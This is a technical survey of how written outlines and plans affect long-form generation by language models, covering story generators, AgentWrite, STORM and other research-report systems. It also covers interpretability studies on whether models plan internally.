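Yao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Plan-and-Write*, planned each story as a list of keywords, one per sentence. The plan for a five-sentence story called "The Bike Accident" might be "Carrie, bike, sneak, nervous, leg". Readers preferred stories with such a plan to stories without one by 41% to 34%, with the remaining answers favouring neither. The study also tried choosing each keyword just before writing its sentence, an early form of an outline that changes during writing, but readers preferred the fixed plan by 50% to 30%. Yao and colleagues suggest that a full plan helps because it lets the model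 look ahead. A plan is also easy to correct. The researchers banned repeated keywords, and a program can find these in a list of five words much more easily than it can detect repetition in a story.

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words by GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of the time. The system first planned a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline, then wrote four passages for each point. GPT-3 could process only 1,024 tokens at a time in these experiments, so the system built a new prompt for every passage from relevant character descriptions, earlier outline points, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the full text of the last passage. It generated several versions of each passage, and two small trained models picked the best one. A final step corrected contradictions in the characters' details.

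Re3's stories sometimes left out parts of even a three-point outline. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) built *DOC* to improve on Re3. It uses a three-level plan in which each point splits into a few smaller events, and most of those split again. It also adds a controller, a small model that raises the scores of tokens likely to lead to the planned event, and raises them more the longer the event takes to appear.

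The ratings below come from two separate experiments, so each row can be compared only with the other row from the same experiment. "Relevant" means faithful to the premise in the first experiment and to the outline in the second.

| Experiment | System | Coherent plot | Relevant | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re3, whole stories | GPT-3 without a plan | 45.7% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| | Re3 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 54.3% |
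| DOC, passages of 1,000–1,500 words | Re3 | 45.1% | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| | DOC | 67.6% | 65.3% | 60.1% |

These gains are large, but the first experiment provides little evidence about outlines for current models. GPT-3 without a plan could use at most the last 768 tokens, so it no longer had the premise after about a quarter of the story. That is an obvious reason for the story to stray from the premise.

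Yang and colleagues also tested Re3 without its planning step, and the share of coherent stories fell from 63% to 47%. However, that version lacked the specially built prompts as well as the outline. Removing the step that picks the best version of each passage lowered the share nearly as much, from 56% to 42%.

The second experiment is a cleaner comparison because both systems used the same underlying model and the same top-level outline. It measures the combined benefit of the extra detail and the controller. When Yang and colleagues removed the lower levels of DOC's outline, the share of passages that followed the top level fell from 65% to 41%. Coherence also fell, from 74% to 62%, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance with only ten stories. Even the full system included only 58.5% of the events at the lowest level of its outline, compared with 37.8% without the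 controller.

### AgentWrite step by step

By 2024, models could read everything they had written so far, which made Re3's assembled prompts largely unnecessary for texts of this length. AgentWrite, the system from Bai and colleagues, gives the model the whole plan and all the earlier text before it writes each part.

If $u$ is the request, $m_i$ the main point of part $i$ and $b_i$ its word budget, then the plan $P$ and each part $s_i$ are

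$$P = \big((m_1, b_1), \dots, (m_n, b_n)\big) = \text{LM}(u), \qquad s_i = \text{LM}(u,\ P,\ s_1, \dots, s_{i-1},\ m_i,\ b_i)$$

where LM stands for one call to the language model.

Suppose a user asks for a 12,000-word history of the bicycle. With AgentWrite's maximum of 1,000 words per part, the plan needs at least twelve parts. Say the model plans fifteen parts of 800 words each. The first four cover the running machine of 1817, the pedal velocipede, the high-wheeler and the chain-driven safety bicycle. Part 5 is about the air-filled tyre and the cycling boom of the 1890s. The fifth call would then receive roughly the following:

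- the user's request (50 words);
- all fifteen lines of the plan (450 words);
- the finished text of parts 1 to 4 (3,200 words);
- the standing instructions, with the line for part 5 repeated at the end (100 words).

That is 3,800 words of input, or about 5,000 tokens, for 800 words of output. The input shows that part 4 has already explained the chain drive and that racing comes later in the plan, so the model should not explain the chain drive again or discuss racing here.

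The input grows by 800 words with each call.

| Call | Text so far | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 words | 600 words |
| 5 | 3,200 words | 3,800 words |
| 10 | 7,200 words | 7,800 words |
| 15 | 11,200 words | 11,800 words |

With $n$ parts of $b$ words and $c$ words of other material in every call, the total input is

$$nc + b \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Here the model reads a total of 93,000 words to write 12,000. Doubling the article to 24,000 words, with thirty such parts, would roughly quadruple the reading to about 380,000 words. The largest single call would still fit easily into a current context window, so the growth mainly affects the amount of computation. The request, the plan and the earlier parts stay the same from one call to the next, so a system that stores its computations for them can avoid processing them again.

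If each of the fifteen parts misses its word budget by about 20%, independently and in either direction, most of the errors cancel and the whole article is typically off by only about 5% ($20\%/\sqrt{15}$). But if every part comes out 20% short, the article does too. AgentWrite can't correct a steady shortfall because, unlike Wan and Chen's system, it doesn't count the words in a part and ask for a new draft.

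### The test on GPT-4o

Bai and colleagues tested AgentWrite with GPT-4o on the 120 writing requests in their benchmark. They used it only for the 58 requests for 2,000 words or more, since GPT-4o could already handle the others in one call. Their parallel variant uses the same kind of plan but generates all the parts at once, so the model writes each one without access to the others.

| Method | Length score, 2,000–4,000 words | Quality, 2,000–4,000 | Length score, over 4,000 | Quality, over 4,000 |
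|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct generation | 65.5 | 93.0 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| AgentWrite | 77.3 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| AgentWrite, parallel | 79.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 80.9 |

The length score for the longest requests rose from 5.6 to 86.8, a change too large for any plausible measurement flaw to explain. In a separate test, AgentWrite produced texts of up to about 20,000 words.

The effect on quality is much less certain. Quality rose by 2.2 points on requests for more than 4,000 words, but there were only 27 such requests, and GPT-4o was judging its own writing. AgentWrite's texts also had far more room to cover their subjects, because direct generation averaged only about 1,550 words when requests asked for 8,000.

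The band from 2,000 to 4,000 words is a fairer test of how splitting affects the writing, because direct generation came closer to the target length there, producing about 1,500 of 2,500 words. AgentWrite lowered quality by 2.8 points in this band. This difference is also small, but it suggests that splitting a text makes it worse when a single call can almost reach the target length.

The scores on the separate criteria fit this explanation. Averaged over all 120 requests, breadth and depth rose from 78.1 to 83.1, while coherence fell from 95.2 to 93.3 and clarity from 93.8 to 89.6. Bai and colleagues describe the losses as about 2%, which is right for coherence but too low for clarity. These averages also understate the effect on long requests, because more than half of the requests were short ones that AgentWrite left alone. On the long requests, the changes must be about twice as large,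 with breadth and depth gaining roughly 10 points, coherence losing 4 and clarity losing 9.

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compares seven writing methods on the same 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One of them, SuperWriter, uses outlines that set a word count for every paragraph. It got the highest score for single chapters on one of two rating scales, with 6.8 out of 10 against 5.7 for direct generation. For whole books, it scored 5.9 and direct generation scored 6.2. Each score averages only three texts, the model judged its own writing, and the outlines came from existing texts instead of a user's request. The result is at most a hint that word budgets help less once a text has many chapters.

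### Sections that can't see each other

AgentWrite's sequential and parallel versions differ only in whether each part can build on the earlier ones, so comparing them isolates the effect of seeing the earlier text. The parallel version, which can't build on earlier parts, matches or slightly beats the sequential version on length, but its quality score is 4.6 points lower in the middle length band and 6.6 points lower in the longest. Coherence drops the most, averaging 88.5 against 93.3 for sequential writing. These averages include short requests, so the coherence gap on long ones is probably about 10 points.

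So a plan with separate calls is enough to reach the target length, but the text is more coherent if the model can read what it has already written. In the bicycle article, suppose the plan assigns the air-filled tyre to part 5, but part 4 has already used the tyre to explain why the safety bicycle replaced the high-wheeler. If the model writes part 5 without seeing part 4, both parts will probably explain the tyre, perhaps with different dates.

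The experiment doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of writing in pieces, however. A program that kept asking for another 800 words, without any outline, might reach the target length too. GLoBo, by He and colleagues, reached most of that length just by stopping the model from ending its answer early. An outline also divides up the subject, but the experiment had no version without an outline for comparison.

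The same trade-off had already appeared in much shorter texts. To get faster answers, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Skeleton-of-Thought*, had models write an outline of three to ten points, with three to five words each, and then expand all the points at the same time, each into a sentence or two. The twelve models they tested answered up to 2.4 times as fast. When rated by a model, the answers scored higher than ordinary ones on variety and relevance, but lower on coherence and immersion. The method worked well for questions whose answers consist of independent points, but poorly for mathematics, coding and writing tasks.

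Speed is also the main reason to write long texts in parallel. The user in the bicycle example would then wait only for the plan and the slowest part, rather than for fifteen parts written one after another. Several later systems try to keep some of that speed, or at least limit how much the input grows, without losing all the coherence.

*RAPID* (2025) adds a list of dependencies to the outline. For each section, the model names the other sections whose content it needs, and the program writes each section after the ones it depends on. Part 5 of the bicycle article might depend on part 4 but not on the part about the running machine. The model draws up this list before any of the text exists, so the list won't include connections that arise during writing, such as a term that part 2 happens to introduce and part 9 also uses.

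*RH-RAG* (2026) writes the sections in order, but instead of the earlier text it gives the model a one- or two-sentence summary of the previous section and a running summary of the whole document. This keeps the input about the same size throughout. However, the summaries lose detail, so if they leave out a date, the model may give a different one later.

*Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* (2025) reports that AgentWrite neglects material in the middle of the input when the user supplies long source documents. Its proposed system searches the sources for passages relevant to the current section and restates them in the prompt. It scores passages by relevance, minus a penalty that is largest near the beginning and end of the input, to favour those the model would otherwise overlook.

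Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogGen* that writing sections in parallel is more stable than writing them in order, as well as faster. If a program writing in order finds in section 5 that section 1 was wrong, correcting section 1 may leave sections 2 to 4 relying on a claim that has been removed. Fixing those sections can create a new conflict with section 5, and the corrections can continue before the rest of the report is written. CogGen writes all the sections separately, then has a reviewer read the complete draft and collect the conflicts before the next round. It accepts a new version only if the reviewer finds it better than the last. This avoids endless corrections, but it relies on a reviewer that notices conflicts across a whole report, and the system has to revise the outline between rounds.

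### Restated points and repeated summaries

AgentWrite's prompt for each part includes an instruction not to repeat the existing text, but the output still restates points and frequently summarizes, so an instruction alone evidently doesn't prevent this.

The habit of ending each part with a summary can also reinforce itself, because once parts 1 to 3 end that way, the call for part 4 contains three examples. If all fifteen parts of the bicycle article ended with a 60-word summary, the summaries would take up 900 words, or 7.5% of the article. A program that checks length by counting words would include them in its total.

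The usual remedy is to revise the finished draft. *GEIS* (2026) has a refining stage that removes redundant material, expands thin sections and adds missing evidence or examples. *SearchArt* (2026) writes its chapters in parallel, then gives the model all of them to connect the argument, make the style uniform and polish the text.

A final pass can bring back the problem the outline was meant to solve if the model has to return the whole revised article. It must then write 12,000 words in one go, and a model that tends to stop early may return a much shorter text. *SearchArt* resumes the writing when an output limit cuts it off, but this doesn't help if the model ends its answer before reaching the limit. Asking only for a list of passages to delete or replace would avoid this problem. Removing repetition also shortens the text, so the article will then miss the target length unless the program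 adds new material.

Repetition can also begin in the outline. DOC discards a proposed event if it is too similar to others in the plan, but it allows an event to repeat the point it belongs to, because the event is part of that point. In one published example, the heroine "meets Brian Johnson and immediately feels drawn to him", and the first event under this point is that she meets him and feels an instant connection. A model that follows such a plan closely will probably write the same scene at length.

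This may be one reason why DOC did badly on repetition when *Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models from 2025. DOC was the most repetitive of the four systems compared. In its scripts of about 10,000 words, about 32% of two-word sequences were duplicates, against 25% for a simpler plan-and-write method. The lengths were similar, so length doesn't explain the difference. The detailed outline had helped a 2022 model stay on its subject, but it didn't prevent repetition in the newer models.

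## Outlines and topical coverage in long factual reports

A factual report has to match a subject that already exists, while a story's writer can invent whatever the outline needs. A history of the bicycle that leaves out the air-filled tyre may still be consistent and well organised, and only a reader who knows the subject will notice the gap. The report's writer also has to find sources, and may not know what to cover before reading some of them.

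Many facts are relevant to more than one section. LongCat-DeepResearch, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, wrote a review of investment theory with a separate call for each section (*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, 2026). One finding from 1992 counted against the theory in one section and motivated it in another. An editing step kept the full account in one place and cut the other to a brief mention with a cross-reference to "S1.5", but the final report's headings didn't show that number.

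### Recreating human articles from a plan

In *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recreate long human-written texts from summaries. They collected 50 research papers averaging about 4,750 words, 68 Wikipedia articles averaging about 3,320 and 48 blog posts averaging about 2,620. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, summarised every section in four or five sentences to make a content plan. A postgraduate student checked a tenth of the documents and judged 89% of their plans adequate.

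In the plan-based condition, the model writes one section per call, using that section's plan and target length and the text so far. In the direct condition, it receives the content plan and the article's target length, and writes everything in one call. Both conditions include a detailed plan, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of writing one section at a time. The plans come from finished human articles, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model can work out what to cover.

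*LongEval* has eight measures. Four assess the whole document on how well it follows the content plan, its length, its redundancy and its consistency. The other four assess the introduction, related work, method and experimental analysis of a research paper. The length score is the percentage of the target length that the model wrote, capped at 100%. Qwen2.5-72B scores the other seven measures, although it also wrote the plans and is one of the models being tested.

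The two conditions were compared only on research papers. A higher repetition score below means less repetition.

| Model | Length: direct | Length: by section | Follows plan: direct | Follows plan: by section | Repetition: direct | Repetition: by section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 93 | 82 | 87 | 82 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 93 | 81 | 85 | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58 | 98 | 84 | 88 | 40 | 72 |
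| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 97 | 86 | 86 | 50 | 60 |
| Average of all nine models | 27 | 88 | 79 | 82 | 69 | 66 |

GPT-4o's overall score, which is the average of the three measures, rose from 61 to 82. Longer text added 24 points, following the plan added about 2, and increased repetition took away about 5.

Wu and colleagues conclude that direct generation produces short, highly redundant texts. But on their own scale, five of the nine models repeated themselves less with direct generation, perhaps because a short text has less room for repetition. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B provide better evidence because they wrote over half the target length in one call. Their direct texts were the most repetitive of the nine models', and writing by section reduced repetition in both.

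The small gain in following the plan is hard to interpret because the judge is lenient. Replacing 90% of the sections in a set of papers with sections from other generated texts lowered the score for following the plan only from 88 to 52.

*LongEval* also asked models for texts of 100 to 32,000 words. Most models wrote the full length when the target was below 400 words, but less than 40% of the target when it was above 4,000. This agrees with the other results on models from 2024.

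### Information content and density

To measure how much information a document contains, *LongEval* multiplies its word count $N$ by the entropy of its word frequencies:

$$I = N \cdot H, \qquad H = -\sum_{w} p_w \log_2 p_w$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of the document's words that are $w$. Information content was higher in longer documents, and higher in the human originals than in the models' versions.

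However, this measure can't detect repetition. If we paste a second copy of a document after the first, every $p_w$ stays the same and $N$ doubles, so the information content doubles although the reader learns nothing new. The measure also doesn't capture density, since it grows with the word count. Dividing by $N$ leaves $H$, which measures the variety of the vocabulary. The measure therefore provides little evidence for the claim in *LongEval* that models struggle with information density in long texts.

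*OmniThink* (2025) measures density as the number of distinct facts relative to the text's length, which is closer to what a reader would mean by the term. A model splits the text into individual facts and removes duplicates. If a 1,000-word report contains 60 distinct facts, pasting in a second copy of the report halves its density. A report could still score well by listing many irrelevant facts, so density can't replace a measure of coverage.

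### STORM: questions first, then an outline

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents STORM, a system that writes Wikipedia-like articles in four steps. STORM is built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

1. The model lists related topics, and a program fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. From these, the model derives up to five perspectives, and the program adds one for basic facts. For an Olympic opening ceremony, one perspective might be that of an event planner, who would ask about transport and the budget.
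2. For each perspective, the model simulates a conversation in which a writer asks an expert up to five questions. It turns each question into web searches, and a filter removes unreliable sources. The expert's answer draws on the rest and can prompt the next question.
3. The model drafts an outline from the topic alone, then improves it using all the conversations.
4. For each section, the program retrieves the sources that best match its headings, and the model writes the text with citations. It writes the sections in parallel, then removes repetition and adds an introduction.

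Shao and colleagues compared the outlines with those of 100 human-written articles using heading soft recall, which gives credit for similar headings as well as identical ones. For a set of headings $A$, it computes a size that counts near-duplicates as roughly one heading:

$$\text{card}(A) = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\sum_{j} \text{Sim}(A_i, A_j)}$$

With $G$ for the human headings and $P$ for the generated ones, the recall is

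$$\frac{\text{card}(G) + \text{card}(P) - \text{card}(G \cup P)}{\text{card}(G)}$$

Suppose the human article has the headings "History" and "Reception", and the generated outline has only "Background". If "Background" counts as identical to "History" and has no similarity to "Reception", the human set has size 2, the generated set has size 1, and the two combined have size 2. The overlap is then 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and dividing it by the size of the human set gives a recall of 50%.

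Even unrelated headings have some similarity, which inflates the score. If every pair of different headings had a similarity of just 0.1, two 16-heading outlines with nothing in common would score 78%. A recall of 90% therefore doesn't mean that an outline covers 90% of the subject. Heading entity recall, the share of names in the human headings that also appear in the outline, is easier to interpret.

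These are the results for outlines by GPT-4, with the average number of sources that each version of STORM found.

| Outline based on | Soft recall | Entity recall | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 87.7% | 34.8% | – |
| One search on the topic | 89.6% | 42.4% | – |
| STORM | 92.7% | 45.9% | 99.8 |
| STORM without perspectives | 92.4% | 42.7% | 54.4 |
| STORM without conversations | 88.8% | 39.3% | 39.6 |

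All three versions of STORM generated the same number of questions. Without conversations, the model generated them all at once, and the outlines were worse than those from a single search. Follow-up questions evidently helped more than perspectives did, even though perspectives nearly doubled the number of sources.

For the finished articles, entity recall is the share of names in the human-written article that also appear in the generated one. A language model scored organisation and coverage out of 5.

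| Method | Entity recall | Organisation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no outline | 7.6% | 4.22 | 4.08 |
| Outline from one search, then a search for each section | 12.6% | 4.79 | 4.70 |
| STORM's research, no outline | 7.4% | 4.87 | 4.37 |
| STORM | 14.1% | 4.82 | 4.88 |

STORM's research raised coverage from 4.70 to 4.88 when the articles being compared were both written from an outline. Adding the outline stage to the same research raised coverage from 4.37 to 4.88 and nearly doubled entity recall. Shao and colleagues say that removing the outline stage made every measure worse, but the organisation score was slightly higher without it.

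The version with an outline also wrote each section in a separate call, using sources chosen for that section. The version without an outline wrote the whole article at once from the conversations, so its lower coverage may come partly from a shorter, less detailed text.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM with the simpler system that also used an outline. Out of 7, they gave STORM 4.00 for both organisation and coverage, and the simpler system 3.25 for organisation and 3.58 for coverage. Only the difference in organisation was statistically significant, so better research may help most by helping the model divide the subject better. Some editors also objected that STORM's articles connected facts in ways the sources didn't support.

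### Outlines that change during the research

STORM does all its searching and finishes its outline before it starts writing. Many newer systems instead revise the outline after each round of search results and use it to guide the next searches. In WebWeaver, one agent (a model that chooses its own next action) alternates between searching and revising the outline. It attaches sources to each section, and a second agent writes each section from its attached sources.

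Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *WebWeaver*, tested it on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-level research tasks. A model judge compares each report with a reference report and calculates

$$100 \cdot \frac{S_\text{report}}{S_\text{report} + S_\text{reference}}$$

A score of 50 means that the report and the reference are equally good. The researchers took tasks on which WebWeaver had produced three successive outlines and wrote a report from each one. The comprehensiveness score rose from 48.85 with the first outline to 50.82 with the third, or from roughly 5% below the reference to 3% above it. But WebWeaver also collected more evidence between outlines, so the gain can't be credited to the revisions alone.

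*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) compares a fixed outline with a changing one more directly, using Qwen3-235B for both. In one version, the model searches, writes a detailed outline and then follows it. In the other, it starts with a short outline, drafts the report and adds subsections where the draft seems thin. The fixed outline scored 49.90 overall on DeepResearch Bench and the changing one 50.72. This difference is small for a benchmark of 100 tasks, and the second version could also search for new evidence as it expanded the report.

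How an outline changes may matter more than whether it changes. *ScaffoldAgent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can split a section, merge overlapping ones or revise one that has weak evidence. After each change, it writes a trial passage to estimate whether the change helped. These are overall scores on DeepResearch Bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model.

| Method | Outline | Score |
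|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | None | 43.7 |
| Search, then write | None | 39.5 |
| STORM | Fixed before writing | 35.3 |
| WebWeaver | Revised between searches | 43.5 |
| ScaffoldAgent, splitting only | Can only grow | 41.7 |
| ScaffoldAgent, no merging | Split and revised | 44.7 |
| ScaffoldAgent | Split, merged and revised | 48.3 |

When its outline could only grow, ScaffoldAgent scored lower than the direct prompt but higher than searching and then writing without an outline. In some runs the outline kept growing until the budget ran out. A system that revises its outline can always add another section for newly found material, so it also needs a way to remove or combine sections.

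STORM's low score is weaker evidence against fixed outlines because STORM was designed for Wikipedia-like articles, not research reports. The direct prompt's score also doesn't reflect a serious weakness, because the judge didn't grade citations. On another benchmark, the direct prompt scored higher than STORM for breadth, but it scored 0 out of 100 for supporting its claims, compared with STORM's 81.5. That comparison used a smaller underlying model, Qwen3-32B.

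### Whether coverage comes from the outline or the searching

An outline can improve coverage by giving the model topics to write about or by leading it to search for material it would otherwise have missed. Dividing a subject into parts can direct the search even without a full outline. In *DeepWriter* (2025), for example, a model splits a request into three to five narrower queries before it retrieves documents.

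*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both coverage and the number of searches for a system that writes briefings for salespeople about potential customers. The system makes its outline before searching, so that the report doesn't drift toward whatever information is easiest to find, and then checks the outline for gaps. Each briefing's coverage is scored from 1 to 5 using a checklist of 124 questions, most of which three sales professionals approved unanimously. The results below are for ten customers.

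| Version | Coverage | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.31 | 417 |
| One step at a time, with all earlier results in the prompt | 4.10 | 480 |
| No explicit criteria for when to stop searching | 4.02 | 288 |
| No check of the outline for gaps | 3.94 | 281 |
| No outline | 3.80 | 255 |

Without an outline, the system made 39% fewer searches and its coverage fell by 0.51. With an outline but no stopping criteria, it made 31% fewer searches and coverage fell by 0.29. This suggests that much of the outline's benefit came from making the system search more. But the version that searched most had lower coverage than the full system, so the number of searches doesn't fully explain the results. An outline may have a larger effect on other tasks, because every briefing here followed a template with predefined sections.

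Better-directed searches can improve coverage even when a system already revises its outline. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a knowledge graph to such a system, recording the people and ideas found so far and the relations between them. Gaps in the graph suggest what to search for next. When the system compared three investors, for example, the graph showed that it hadn't checked whether one of them emphasised opportunity cost. The outline alone led only to more general searches about him.

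With GPT-5, the graph raised comprehensiveness on DeepResearch Bench from 51.7 to 53.8, about as much as WebWeaver gained over three outlines. It also increased the number of citations that supported their claims from 66 to 80 per report. But the outlines improved as well, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of searching from that of outlining either.

*LongCat-DeepResearch* allows a somewhat cleaner comparison. Three planners each do a brief search and propose a plan, and the system merges and revises their proposals. Separate researchers then search and write one section each, without changing the plan. On a subset of tasks from DeepResearch Bench II, which checks reports against thousands of specific requirements taken from expert articles, the full system scored 48.7. It scored 44.7 with one planner and a simpler revision process, and 45.6 with the full plan but a single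 researcher for the whole report. Both planning and detailed research seem to matter, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate either one, because the planning includes some searching and the single researcher also had to write the whole report.

A more complete plan doesn't always produce a better report. In another test of the same system, one round of criticism and revision raised the plan's coverage of the required points from 60.5% to 63.1%, but the finished report's score fell from 85.1 to 84.3. A report can omit points from its plan and include other material that researchers found.

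An outline can also improve the writing after the search is finished. Li, Guan and colleagues gave WebWeaver's writer either all the evidence at every step or only the sources attached to the current section. Giving it only those sources raised the insight score from 42.7 to 50.0 and citation accuracy from 87% to 93%. *FS-Researcher* (2026) reports that texts written in one go from collected evidence tend to read like lists of facts, with little explanation. Its system therefore makes an outline after gathering the evidence and writes one section per session.

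Stronger models may need less of this help. Choubey and colleagues tested a simplified version of their system, with a single research agent that could search the web, on DeepResearch Bench. With GPT-4.1, it raised comprehensiveness to 48.0, from 25.6 when the model had only a search tool. With GPT-5.1, the increase was only from 50.7 to 54.9, and readability fell slightly. But Meituan's LongCat-2.0, another newer model, still benefited clearly. On DeepResearch Bench II, it scored 33.1 when it searched and wrote a report directly, and 48.7 with the full process of planning, research and editing.

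## Planning by the model itself

A stronger model may gain less from an outline because it already partly plans the text, either internally or in its reasoning text. Researchers have looked for internal plans by examining what a model computes as it writes. They have also trained similar models with and without a written plan to see whether the plan helps.

### What a model's activations contain about the next paragraph

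As a model processes a token, each layer computes several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning a paragraph if its activations contain information about the paragraph before the model starts writing it. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, on up to a million texts it had written. They took the activations at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried two ways of turning them into text.

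The first method, which needs no training, copies the activations into a second copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and lets it continue writing. The second trains a linear map from the activations to a list of 1,024 numbers that encodes a paragraph's meaning, and another model turns those numbers into text. Pochinkov and colleagues measured how similar each result was to the paragraph Llama had actually written, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

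| How the paragraph was produced | Similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Written from an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Continued from the copied activations | 0.43 |
| Written from the real paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Reconstructed with the trained map | 0.55 |
| Written again with the prompt and all earlier paragraphs | 0.82 |

The activations therefore gave about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens. They contained much more about its subject than about its details. With the trained map, 76% of the reconstructions were in a related field or closer, but only 3% shared moderately detailed facts with the real paragraph. Continuations from the copied activations got the subject right less often (43%) but shared moderately detailed facts more often (15%).

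Some of this information may not be a plan, because activations also reflect the prompt and the earlier paragraphs, which the empty-prompt comparison lacked. If a document is about volcanoes, its next paragraph probably is too, and a decoder could guess that even if the model had planned nothing.

An experiment on Gemma 2 9B partly addresses this problem. The model wrote two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and Pochinkov and colleagues generated continuations from its activations at different points in the text. Over 20 pairs of topics, the continuations' average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the blank line between the paragraphs, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. So the activations at the blank line contain more than the topic of the text so far. The earlier activations contain little about the second paragraph, which suggests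 that the model starts planning a paragraph only when it reaches it.

The evidence for a plan of the whole document is weaker. Pochinkov and colleagues used a linear map to try to recover an outline of up to five points from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the first word of the answer. About 54% of the recovered outlines matched the subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the real outline. The prompts had already given the kind of text, its title and its topics, so matching the subject doesn't require a plan. The model may have no outline in advance, or it may have one that this method missed because a linear map can't find it or because it is spread over many tokens.

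### Plans for a rhyme or a short answer

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, changed the activations and looked at what the model wrote next. They distinguish forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which that representation influences the words leading up to it.

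Maar and colleagues' main test uses rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", represented the word "rabbit" before starting the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the second line more often ended in another rhyme, such as "habit". This evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect, so Maar and colleagues developed a simpler test and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

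To change a planned rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they average the activations at the end of many first lines that rhyme with each word, and take the difference:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

They added $s$ to the activations at one token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second line normally. In all but the weakest models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without adding $s$.

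The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote that a house had stood for years "enduring every trick". With the rhyme changed to "pain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain". To measure this effect, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the rest of the second line evidently led up to that rhyme.

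The same method worked on short answers. When Maar and colleagues changed the planned answer from a noun that takes "an" to one that takes "a", the models' choice of article before the noun changed too. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally showed stronger planning.

This is much better evidence of planning than *ParaScopes* provides, because changing the representation changed the text. However, the plan covers only one line of verse or a short answer, and rhyming couplets practically require a writer to think of the last word in advance, which ordinary prose rarely does.

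### How a model's own output changes its plan

A model might start with a longer plan and then move away from it. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that this happens because a model's own text differs from the human text in its prompt. They describe the model as weighing each possible response $s$ to the text so far, $I$, by

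$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is how common such a response is in general, and $P(I \mid s)$ is how well it fits the text so far. With only a human prompt, the model is uncertain about what fits, so it relies more on what is common. As it adds its own text, $P(I \mid s)$ has more influence and the plan shifts towards a response that fits better. An early plan would then be a poor guide to the later text, but the plan should change less as the model writes more.

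In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. A regression then predicted later numbers in a list from the model's earlier activations. The predictions were much less accurate for numbers further ahead. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, or the third number ahead, they became more accurate as the list grew. By the end of the list, the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and close to all of it for Qwen.

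Yan and colleagues predict this pattern, but loops could also produce it, because the models always picked the most probable token and a repetitive list is easy to predict.

The second experiment gives mixed support to the idea that human text causes the initial bias. The models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and then a list of 64 numbers they had written themselves. If the idea is right, the first new number should be closer to the true average when a model continues its own list. With a true average of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the drawn numbers and 9.4 after its own. But the difference was significant for five of the true averages, and Llama's first number was closer after its own list for only three of them and further away for two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant.

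Neither experiment involved prose. If the account holds for prose, a model's internal plan at the start of a long text would be an unreliable guide to its later sections. A written plan would have the advantage of staying the same, and would also be in the model's own words.

So far, there is little evidence that models form an internal plan that could replace an outline for a long report. The plans these studies detected reach the end of a line, a few numbers ahead or the general subject of the next paragraph, while a 10,000-word text may have a hundred paragraphs. The studies of open models used short texts and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so a much larger model could plan further ahead.

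### Training a model to write its plan first

Bai and colleagues tested whether a written plan helps a model that can already write long texts in one call. They had trained LongWriter-9B partly on long texts from AgentWrite. For a second version, they put AgentWrite's plan at the start of each text, so the model learned to write a plan and then the text in the same answer. They removed the plan from the model's answers before scoring them.

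| Requested length | Length score: text only | Length score: plan first | Quality: text only | Quality: plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 83.9 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| 500–2,000 | 75.6 | 79.4 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 85.2 |
| Over 4,000 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 77.3 | 75.0 |
| All requests | 78.6 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 81.8 |

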